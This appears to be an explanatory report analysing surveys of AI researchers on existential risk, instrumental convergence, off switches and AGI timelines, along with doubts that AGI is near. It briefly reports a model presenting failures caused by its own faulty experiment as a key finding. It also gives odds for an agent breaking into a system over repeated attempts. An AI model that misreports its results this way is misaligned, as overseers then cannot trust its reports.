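| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
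| Instrumental convergence | Very different goals giving an agent the same sub-goals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

At least 37% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, and probably a good many more, although Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it. The 21% are the people who knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% or so must have said they knew a little, and the remaining 63% include people who had heard the term but knew no more than that.

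In the machine-learning half of the quiz, 43% of these experts barely recognised the term "empirical risk minimisation", though almost anyone who trains a neural network is doing it. Some of the 63% who knew little or nothing about the term "instrumental convergence" probably also know the idea without the name. In a later part of the survey, 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. Unless the people who dropped out in between were very unusual, at least about one respondent in seven accepted the idea while knowing little or nothing about the term.

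### Nine statements about AI

Field based that later part on interviews from March 2022, in which Vael Gates presented around 100 AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred to read technical material by other machine-learning researchers and were less keen on philosophy. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and turned the most common ones into nine statements. Respondents scored each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

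| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
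| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

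The last statement got the most support, at 77%, and Field presents it as a consensus. But 43% also thought that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that aircraft engineers should worry about crashes and that newspapers exaggerate the danger of flying. The statement doesn't mention AGI or loss of control either, so a researcher worried about terrorists using chatbots could agree with it. The 77% shows that few experts think catastrophic risks are outside their responsibility, but it is weak evidence that they accept the argument about AGI.

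The safety researchers stand out, but probably only seven of them answered these questions. Just 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final third of the survey, and every average in the safety researchers' column is a whole number of sevenths.

The safety researchers and the academics disagreed much more about whether people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, where their averages were 1.64 apart, than about whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, where they were only 0.36 apart. So these academics were nearly as willing as the safety researchers to accept the idea behind instrumental convergence, but much less convinced that it leads to anything people couldn't stop.

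### Two views of AI, or one scale?

Field's main conclusion is that experts hold one of two views of AI. People with the tool view think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work, and they want AGI sooner. People with the agent view expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, think researchers should worry about catastrophe and want AGI to be developed slowly.

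Asked when people should build AGI, 23% of respondents said as fast as possible, 28% said soon, 42% said eventually but not soon, and 7% said never. Those who answered "soon" averaged 3.4 on the off-switch statement, and those who answered "never" averaged 1.8.

However, the tool view and the agent view look more like two ends of a spectrum than two separate camps, with plenty of people in between. The evidence for the two views is that answers to certain statements tend to go together, which can happen without people dividing into two groups. The average answer to the statement that future AIs will be tools was 3.06, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and the links between statements were often weak. For example, thinking AGI is too far away to worry about had a correlation of 0.33 with thinking the risks are overstated, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one.

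### Does knowing the terms make experts more worried?

Field suggests that experts' scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. This applies the deficit explanation, the hypothesis that people reject the risk because they lack information, to people who build AI. At first sight, the numbers support it. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of everyone else.

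The correlations are less impressive. The strongest, between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the off-switch statement, was 0.30, which means that one answer accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. Knowledge of the alignment problem, the best known of the four safety concepts, was barely correlated with people's beliefs (0.12 at most). None of the three safety concepts in this analysis had a correlation above 0.09 with thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field nevertheless writes in the conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern. A chart in the paper also marks a correlation of 0.17 as statistically significant, while the appendix gives a p-value of 0.12 for another of the same size, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

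A handful of safety researchers may also account for part of the pattern. If 23% of the 87 people who finished knew scalable oversight fairly well, that is 20 people, and the 15% of them who agreed about the off switch is three. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the off switch, which is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven were among the 20, removing them leaves three who agreed out of 13, or 23%. The gap between those who knew the concept and those who didn't would shrink from 26 points to 18, and it would depend on the answers of 13 people. Most of the seven came from a single fellowship. People who are already worried about AI are the most likely to take a job in AI safety, so these researchers would have known the vocabulary and worried about the risk whether or not one caused the other.

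The same method could also be used to argue that fear of AGI comes from not understanding machine learning. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about, and this correlation (0.28) was nearly as strong as the best result for the safety concepts. That argument would have as little justification as Field's opposite claim.

### Four texts and no clear change

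Giving people information is a better way to test whether it changes their minds. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and asked for their views on the nine statements before and after. One reading was an extract about alignment by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook. Another came from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning by Bill Joy that deals mostly with other technologies. The third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

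None of the readings clearly changed anyone's mind. Afterwards, respondents were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned, but the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. People who read Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario changed their views about as little as people who read the WIRED article. Respondents rated Russell's extract the most plausible and convincing, which fits Gates's earlier finding that researchers prefer to hear from other researchers.

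Field reads this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust and that people may be defensive about them. That could be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. With about 22 readers for each text, it could have detected only a large change, and less than five minutes of reading is a small influence compared with a career's worth of opinions. Some unpersuaded readers also gave reasons. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another compared the method to extrapolating Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, until they were smaller than physics allows.

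### A number for extinction

AI researchers' best-known estimate of the risk is a median 5% probability that AI will lead to human extinction or something comparable. It comes from a survey by AI Impacts, which wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered to pay them for their time. Of these, 2,778 (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results.

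Each respondent got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

- How likely are future AI advances to cause it? The median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.
- How likely is it that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it? The median was 10%, and 51% said 10% or more.
- How likely are AI advances to cause it within the next 100 years? The median was 5%, and 41% said 10% or more.

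Answers to the first question varied very widely. The median was 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2%, which is much higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. Gao found a similar pattern when he asked 21 people at ICLR 2025, another big AI conference, for their probability of doom. The median was 10% and the mean was 18.7%.

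The answers to the second question are odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more probable than all of them together. The difference between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance, but the second figure should have been clearly lower unless researchers think loss of control accounts for nearly all the danger. More likely, they answered both questions from the same rough feeling that the risk is small but not negligible.

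In a fourth question, all respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction", was again 5%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5% or more.

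Grace and colleagues also asked some of the researchers about the argument itself. After reading a summary of Russell's worry that an advanced AI will carry out a request literally even when the result is not what people wanted, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field. They didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. On another question, respondents rated how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median respondent rated only one trait, taking actions to gain power, as less than 50% likely, so many of these researchers seem to have doubted the fourth step of the argument in particular.

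All of this describes opinion in 2023, before the systems that people now argue about existed. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace was still describing the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November by another team, used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

### The critics of the 5% figure, and Grace's reply

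Several researchers objected to the survey when the results came out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer", and he objected to having to assume that machines will surpass people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the conferences on AI ethics. Others noted that AI Impacts got some of its money from effective altruists, members of a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

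The assumption that Dietterich disliked doesn't seem to have inflated the results. It applied to the fourth question, where 38% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10%. The three extinction questions didn't include that assumption, and their figures were higher.

Grace answers most of the other complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so worried researchers had no special reason to accept it. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so sceptics didn't quit in large numbers when extinction came up. On funding, she says money for this kind of work was easy to find, and a team trying to please its donors would be unlikely to spend $100,000 of their money paying respondents in order to reduce bias. She had also written what she considers one of the best pieces on the case against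 AI driving humanity extinct.

Her best evidence that committed worriers aren't responsible for the headline figure comes from respondents who weren't interested in the subject. She looked separately at those who had thought "a little" or "very little" (the lowest option, "I can't remember thinking about this") about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%.

This rebuts the charge of bias. But if people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same answer as everyone else, nobody should treat that answer as a considered estimate. Grace also reports a result relevant to Field's theory: respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who hadn't. Familiarity went with slightly more worry, as it had in Field's far smaller sample.

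Some also suspect that people who write "5%" mean only "very unlikely". In a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates who had first seen examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who hadn't. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once.

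She concedes that researchers' predictions are inconsistent. In the same survey, their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations are made of tasks. She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much is for the "disempowerment" in the question. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the danger is 5%, but it is good evidence that most AI researchers in 2023 didn't regard the danger as zero, which matters because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried.

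### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London tried to survey AI researchers without suggesting extinction to them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as people with privileged access to the future. In the summer of 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take a survey that included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, and 3,718 people wrote a response to that question.

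Only 3.4% of those answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first (10.6%), then misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). One respondent wasn't worried about an AI going rogue like HAL 9000, but about how people use much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit. 87% of respondents thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

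The survey also has weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed are about 4% of those they invited, a much lower share than AI Impacts achieved. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that respondents also answered before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying.

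The 3.4% depends on how the team sorted the answers, too. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer reading and labelling thousands of them by hand, and says that the figure "doesn't tell the full story". Another 4.0% of answers went under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under unspecified safety fears and 1.0% under disempowerment. An answer could have up to three labels, so these groups may overlap, but together they make up somewhere between 4% and 12%. At the top of that range, worries of this family would be more common than malicious use. (Anyone who merges categories on one side should do it on the other as well, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some form of bad or careless use.)

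Grace and colleagues asked how likely one particular disaster is, and about half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe for the whole species. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for the single biggest worry, and about one in thirty named such a catastrophe. These findings are compatible, because the second question measures which risk is most on researchers' minds rather than how likely they think it is. Similarly, a homeowner asked what most worries them about their house will probably mention the damp or the boiler, even though they see a small chance that it will burn down one day and have insurance.

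An open question with room for one answer makes every worry look rare. In the London survey, 8.8% named misinformation as their main worry, but when Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a list of 11 possible problems, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 8.8% is therefore poor evidence that researchers don't care about misinformation, and the 3.4% is equally poor evidence that they dismiss existential risk.

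The two surveys ranked AI catastrophe similarly among researchers' concerns. When Grace and colleagues sorted their 11 problems by how many people called each an extreme concern, misinformation came first, and a powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came seventh. Together, the surveys suggest that in 2023 and 2024 most researchers thought an AI catastrophe was possible, but few considered it their main concern. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. About 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

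AI researchers may have become more supportive of slowing AI development since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. The questions are too different to measure the change, but the apparent shift fits the public statements of some insiders. In September 2026, a leading researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

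Other recent figures sound more alarming than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts, who thought in late 2025 that 18 of 24 kinds of risk from AI each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A disaster that killed a million people would be terrible, but more than 99.9% of humanity would survive.

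### Who misunderstands whom

Field thinks that researchers aren't worried enough because they don't know the research on AI safety. Many researchers, in turn, think other people are worried because they misunderstand AI. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely, and only 17% said not much or hardly at all. The London team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), similarly found that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, in which people who mistrust a technology do so out of ignorance.

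The researchers have reason to think the public misunderstands AI, since many Americans believe a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. But someone can be wrong about how a chatbot works and still be right to worry about it. Many of these researchers themselves gave a substantial probability to the catastrophe that they thought other people feared because they misunderstood AI. In the London survey, more researchers named the public's poor understanding of AI as their main worry (5.4%) than named existential risk.

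## Doubt that AGI can be built or is near

Anyone who thinks that AGI is impossible, or centuries away, can ignore the rest of the argument that it is dangerous. In 2025 a volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, wrote that the most common objection from students and passers-by was that AI wouldn't be very powerful. This is only one campaigner's recollection, but it fits Gao's finding that at most 35% of Americans think superhuman AI is possible. People have several reasons for this doubt, some much better than others.

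### Judging AI by its worst failures

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review uses a word problem to show how irrelevant details can mislead language models. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on arithmetic problems when an irrelevant detail like this was added.

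A model's failure on an easy problem shows how unreliable it can be, but is poor evidence of the hardest problems it can solve. Mitchell points out that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, and that in AI it doesn't. Someone who can't do the arithmetic in the kiwi problem can't do calculus either, but a model can fail that problem and solve a much harder one. People who judge a model as they would a person will naturally conclude from such a failure that it can't be anywhere near doing research.

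For some purposes, an AI's worst performance matters most. Suppose an AI agent has a 95% chance of getting each step of a job right, and the job has 20 steps that must all be right. It will finish correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). So a person who says that AI can't replace a bookkeeper because it sometimes makes absurd mistakes may have a good point about bookkeeping, but those mistakes are weaker evidence that AI isn't dangerous. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, provided nobody notices the failures and stops it.

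The failures have also changed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tested Anthropic's newest model against a limited definition of AGI, which requires it to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He called it "almost" AGI and said its unevenness was no longer about simple errors. He asked it to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's famously hard 1941 literature course. The model covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major mistakes when he checked it himself and with other AI systems. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a childish game with bells to ring. Mollick had to point out each problem, and the model then fixed it within minutes. People who test AI with trick questions will miss faults like these, and may not see how few other faults there are.

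### Impressions that go out of date

In early 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, tried to have AI do parts of his job, and Epoch AI published the results. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked fine on the surface but had so many errors of fact and style that Ho would rather have started again. Another system, asked to move a finished article onto the group's website and newsletter, transferred some of it but handled the footnotes badly.

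A reader who tried something similar that winter had good reason to give up. By October, however, Epoch had dropped one basic chart-making task from its tests because a newer model usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an even faster change in the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty.

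Most people have no reason to retest AI every few months, and many use it mainly through a free chatbot or the summary above their search results. Published research becomes outdated for a similar reason. Fortune's *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (2026) reported in April that AI could meet only low standards on specific workplace tasks. That was fair for the models MIT had tested, which were older than those on sale by the autumn.

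Outdated impressions can also lead people to overrate AI. Companies choose their demonstrations, and a person who remembers an impressive one may overestimate how well the product works in everyday use. The remedy for both errors is to ask which model somebody used, and when.

### Cryptocurrency and earlier AI booms

Some doubters liken AI to cryptocurrency, and some of the same investors have indeed promoted both, in much the same language. That is a reason to distrust a sales pitch, and some people also distrust the warnings, which they take for marketing. But the resemblance is weak evidence about the technology itself. The price of a digital coin depends largely on what other people will pay for it, whereas anyone can check whether a model has repaired a program by running the program.

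Whether AI shares are overpriced is a separate question from whether AGI is possible. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the internet kept growing.

AI's own history is a stronger reason for doubt than cryptocurrency is. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Brooks describes repeated cycles of hype since the field got its name in 1956. Several ended in an "AI winter", when funding dried up. In a recent example he gives, social scientists studied what other work truck drivers could do once self-driving trucks displaced them, but the trucks did not arrive when predicted.

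Simon's and Minsky's predictions failed, as have many others since, so it is sensible to discount any date that an AI company offers. The missed deadlines show that forecasters have been too optimistic, which is a good reason to add years to an estimate. They are only weak evidence that AGI will never be built, because forecasts that set too early a date are wrong even for things that eventually happen.

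Brooks also borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who liken talking about "AI" as one thing to having only the word "vehicle" for skateboards, container ships and nuclear submarines. He uses it to criticize hype, because people take a claim about one system and apply it to all of them. It applies equally to doubters who cite delays in self-driving trucks as evidence about AI's ability in mathematics.

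Some writers explain this sort of doubt psychologically. Rosenberg, who has written about the risks of superintelligence for over a decade, argued in *The rise of AI denialism* that people say AI is stalling because society has entered denial, the first stage of grief, over losing its intellectual supremacy. Mind Matters (2026) replied that he presents disagreement as a coping mechanism and names nobody who makes the claims he attacks. The reply has a point, because although Rosenberg may be right about some people, he offers no measurement of their motives, and any objection can be dismissed as more denial. One could as easily say that believers are flattered to be living at the turning point of history, but neither claim is evidence about what the machines can do.

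### The idea sounds like science fiction

Films about rebellious machines may make people afraid of AI, as the polls suggested, but they can also make the danger easier to dismiss. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, an advocacy paper about how to campaign on AI, argue that killer robots and charismatic heroes make audiences feel that an AI takeover belongs with superhero villains. The same person can be frightened by a story in the cinema and embarrassed to hear it repeated at a meeting.

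Talk of AGI also embarrasses researchers for professional reasons, which AAAI (2025) traces to the AI winters. After the field had over-promised, other computer scientists viewed it with suspicion, and many machine learning specialists avoided the term "artificial intelligence" altogether. AI researchers learned not to speculate about the future and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom. A student who entered the field in those years would have picked up the idea that serious people don't talk about machines taking over, even though no one had refuted the possibility.

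The worry is also older than the films people usually mention. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, said in 1951 that we should "expect the machines to take control".

There is some sense in distrusting the idea of AGI because it appears in science fiction, since many fictional inventions have never been built. But writers choose machines that make good stories, so an idea's popularity in fiction is not evidence for or against it. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety says that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering a leading AI system with plain English sentences, such as an instruction to answer as a wise and peaceful person might. Developers now do this routinely.

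### Consciousness, bodies and what only humans have

Other people accept that AI is impressive but think real intelligence needs something that no computer has. A body is the candidate with the most scientific support. In 2022 the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. Mitchell supports this view by arguing that children learn by intervening in the world, and that they are curious, want things, and care about what happens to them, while a language model learns by predicting words that somebody else has written. She suspects this is why models make unhuman mistakes.

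The AAAI chapter on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot) also argues that acting on the world helps a system learn what causes what. A system that only reads or watches learns which things go together. A toddler who keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair is learning about causes by experiment. Of the AI researchers who chose to answer the survey's questions on embodiment, 75% agreed that it matters for the future of the field.

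Yet the same chapter says that a body is "not strictly necessary" for learning causes, and that there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to building embodied machines that match or exceed people. So even the specialists who care most about bodies are describing work still to be done. LeCun and Browning's claim also concerns a system trained on language alone, whereas developers now also train models by trial and error and let them act inside computers, where mistakes have consequences. A model can do far less there than in a kitchen, but it can still intervene and observe the results.

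The objection that machines cannot be conscious concerns whether they have experiences, while most definitions of AGI refer to what a system can do. Chess programs beat people even though, as far as anyone knows, they experience nothing. Someone who argues that certain abilities require experience should be able to name one that AI will never have. Otherwise, machines that feel nothing could still take people's jobs or do worse harm. The same applies to the belief that only humans have souls, which may be true but does not imply anything about whether a computer can plan a cyberattack.

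The doubt that a system without a body can be AGI does hold under some definitions. Hassabis includes physical skill in AGI, and by that standard a system confined to a data centre is not AGI, however clever it is.

### Why people underestimate repeated doubling

People may also doubt that AGI is near because they underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same proportion in each period, such as doubling every three months. This tendency is called exponential growth bias. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) describes the error as treating the curve as a straight line.

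Suppose an ability starts at 1 and doubles every three months. After two years, or eight doublings, it reaches 256. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same gain of 1 every three months would predict 9. The last column below shows growth that starts out almost the same but has a ceiling of 20.

| Months | Doubling every three months | Straight line | Growth with a ceiling of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
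| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 16 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 18 | 64 | 7 | 15.4 |
| 24 | 256 | 9 | 18.6 |

At six months the straight line gives 3 instead of 4, which looks like a small error, but by the end it is too low by a factor of 28.

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how far people underestimate exponential growth. Teichman and Zamir (2022) recount an experiment by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria in which 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer and two thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people grossly underestimated growth whether they saw a series of numbers or a graph. The error was considerably smaller when the quantity was falling instead, but even then only about a quarter of the people shown numbers performed as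 the mathematics requires.

The bias also depends on how growth is described. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, gave one group a percentage growth rate and another group the doubling time. The bias was much smaller in the second group. The example above may show why. Doubling every three months means growing by about 26% a month, but a person who hears "26% a month for two years" may well multiply 26 by 24 and expect a bit more than a sevenfold increase, while a person who hears "doubles every three months" only has to count eight doublings.

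People also don't realise how bad they are at estimating exponential growth. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that laboratory participants were overconfident in their answers and in their ability to get the right ones with a spreadsheet. Similarly, when Cordes and colleagues offered people help with the arithmetic, the amount they would pay for it was barely related to how much it would have helped them.

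Trippenbach and colleagues apply this to AI, saying that forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development feel unrealistic because the public has no intuition for exponential growth. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the experiments on the bias used calculations with known answers. Participants in those experiments also saw the beginning of the series. Most of the public has never seen a graph of AI progress, so a good deal of their doubt probably comes from not knowing the trend.

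A worse difficulty is that nobody knows whether AI ability will keep growing exponentially, or even what unit to measure it in. Schonger and Sele note that most or all processes usually described as exponential run into some limit, so an S-shaped curve may fit better in the long run. The table's last column shows such a curve. After three months it stands at 1.9 instead of 2, a gap nobody would notice in real data. After two years it stands at less than 19. Someone who assumed continued doubling would have predicted 256, which is too high by a factor of nearly 14, while someone who assumed linear growth would have predicted 9, which is too low by a factor of about two. Underestimating exponential growth and assuming that it will continue are both well-established mistakes.

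### The experts who doubt present methods

Many AI researchers doubt that scaling up current models will lead to AGI. AAAI surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report, and TechSpot reports that 76% thought adding more computing power and data to current AI models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it. About a fifth of those surveyed were students. Universities were the main affiliation for 67%, and corporate laboratories for 19%.

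According to The Decoder, the report gives specific reasons for doubt: AI systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously, lack the structured memory for past events that people have, reason poorly about causes and have a poor grasp of the physical world.

The 76% figure probably comes from fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and 55% chose reasoning, 36% hype and 31% embodied AI. If AGI was about as popular, the figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people with a particular interest in the subject.

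The wording is also narrower than the headlines about it. A researcher can think that scaling present methods won't produce AGI and still expect somebody to invent a better method in five years. A researcher can also doubt present methods and fear AGI. Stuart Russell, whose warning about alignment Field gave to experts, is one of the best-known researchers to warn about loss of control. He contributed to the AAAI report and, TechSpot reports, called the vast investment in scaling "misplaced".

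In the same survey, 79% of those who answered Brooks's questions disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matches reality. He takes this to mean that people overrate AI. The question didn't distinguish overrating from underrating, but given the chapter's subject, most respondents probably meant hype.

### What AI could and couldn't do in 2026

Some expectations recorded in the AAAI survey, published in March 2025, now look wrong. About 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write explicit rules and logic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of the model that Brockman called AGI, credits advances in training neural networks. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems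 that run up to research level, and had helped solve long-open mathematical problems. For mathematics, at least, the estimate of one half looks much too high.

Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, cautioned that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence. MindStudio adds that OpenAI's chart compared Astra with older models that had worked under less favourable conditions, so the jump may look larger than it was.

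These results refute several popular doubts. A system that helps settle open problems is doing more than repeating its training text, because the text didn't contain the answers. Progress also hadn't stopped by 2025, though it could still stop in 2027. The results are less conclusive about scaling, because the models of 2026 succeeded partly because of tools and new kinds of training, as well as size. The 76% may be right about scaling alone, but that may not matter much, since developers also use these other methods.

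Results were very different on ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. A colleague would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities, where a careful human researcher would first have suspected the setup.

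In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that all six newer models in the next round also fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

Some of this results from how Epoch builds the test. It had dropped the chart-making task, so the remaining tasks lean towards work that AI still fails. Eleven tasks from one research group are also a small sample of the world's work. Even so, the models did worst on open-ended jobs that need judgment, where Mollick also found them weakest, and a system that can't tell a discovery from its own mistake is not yet as good as a competent researcher.

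AI research, which could let AI speed up its own development, falls between the mathematics and the office jobs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought Astra was finally the automated research intern he had wanted. A system at that level is useful but still needs someone to check its work.

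The results of 2026 therefore do not refute the doubts about judgment, unsupervised work and physical skill, and no benchmark addresses the doubt about consciousness. Whether these doubts support the view that AGI is far away depends on how long the gaps in ability last. Ho tried to give AI parts of his job, and it failed at all of them. He then put the chance that it would produce a publishable article at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2028 or early 2029.

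## The belief that AI is a tool that can be switched off

Some people expect machines to become cleverer than humans and still see nothing to fear. The best known is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of AMI Labs. He says there is no such thing as AGI. But *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a summary of a talk he gave at MIT, quotes him as accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", which most people would call AGI. Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* quotes a Financial Times interview in which he called fears of AI wiping out humanity "preposterous".

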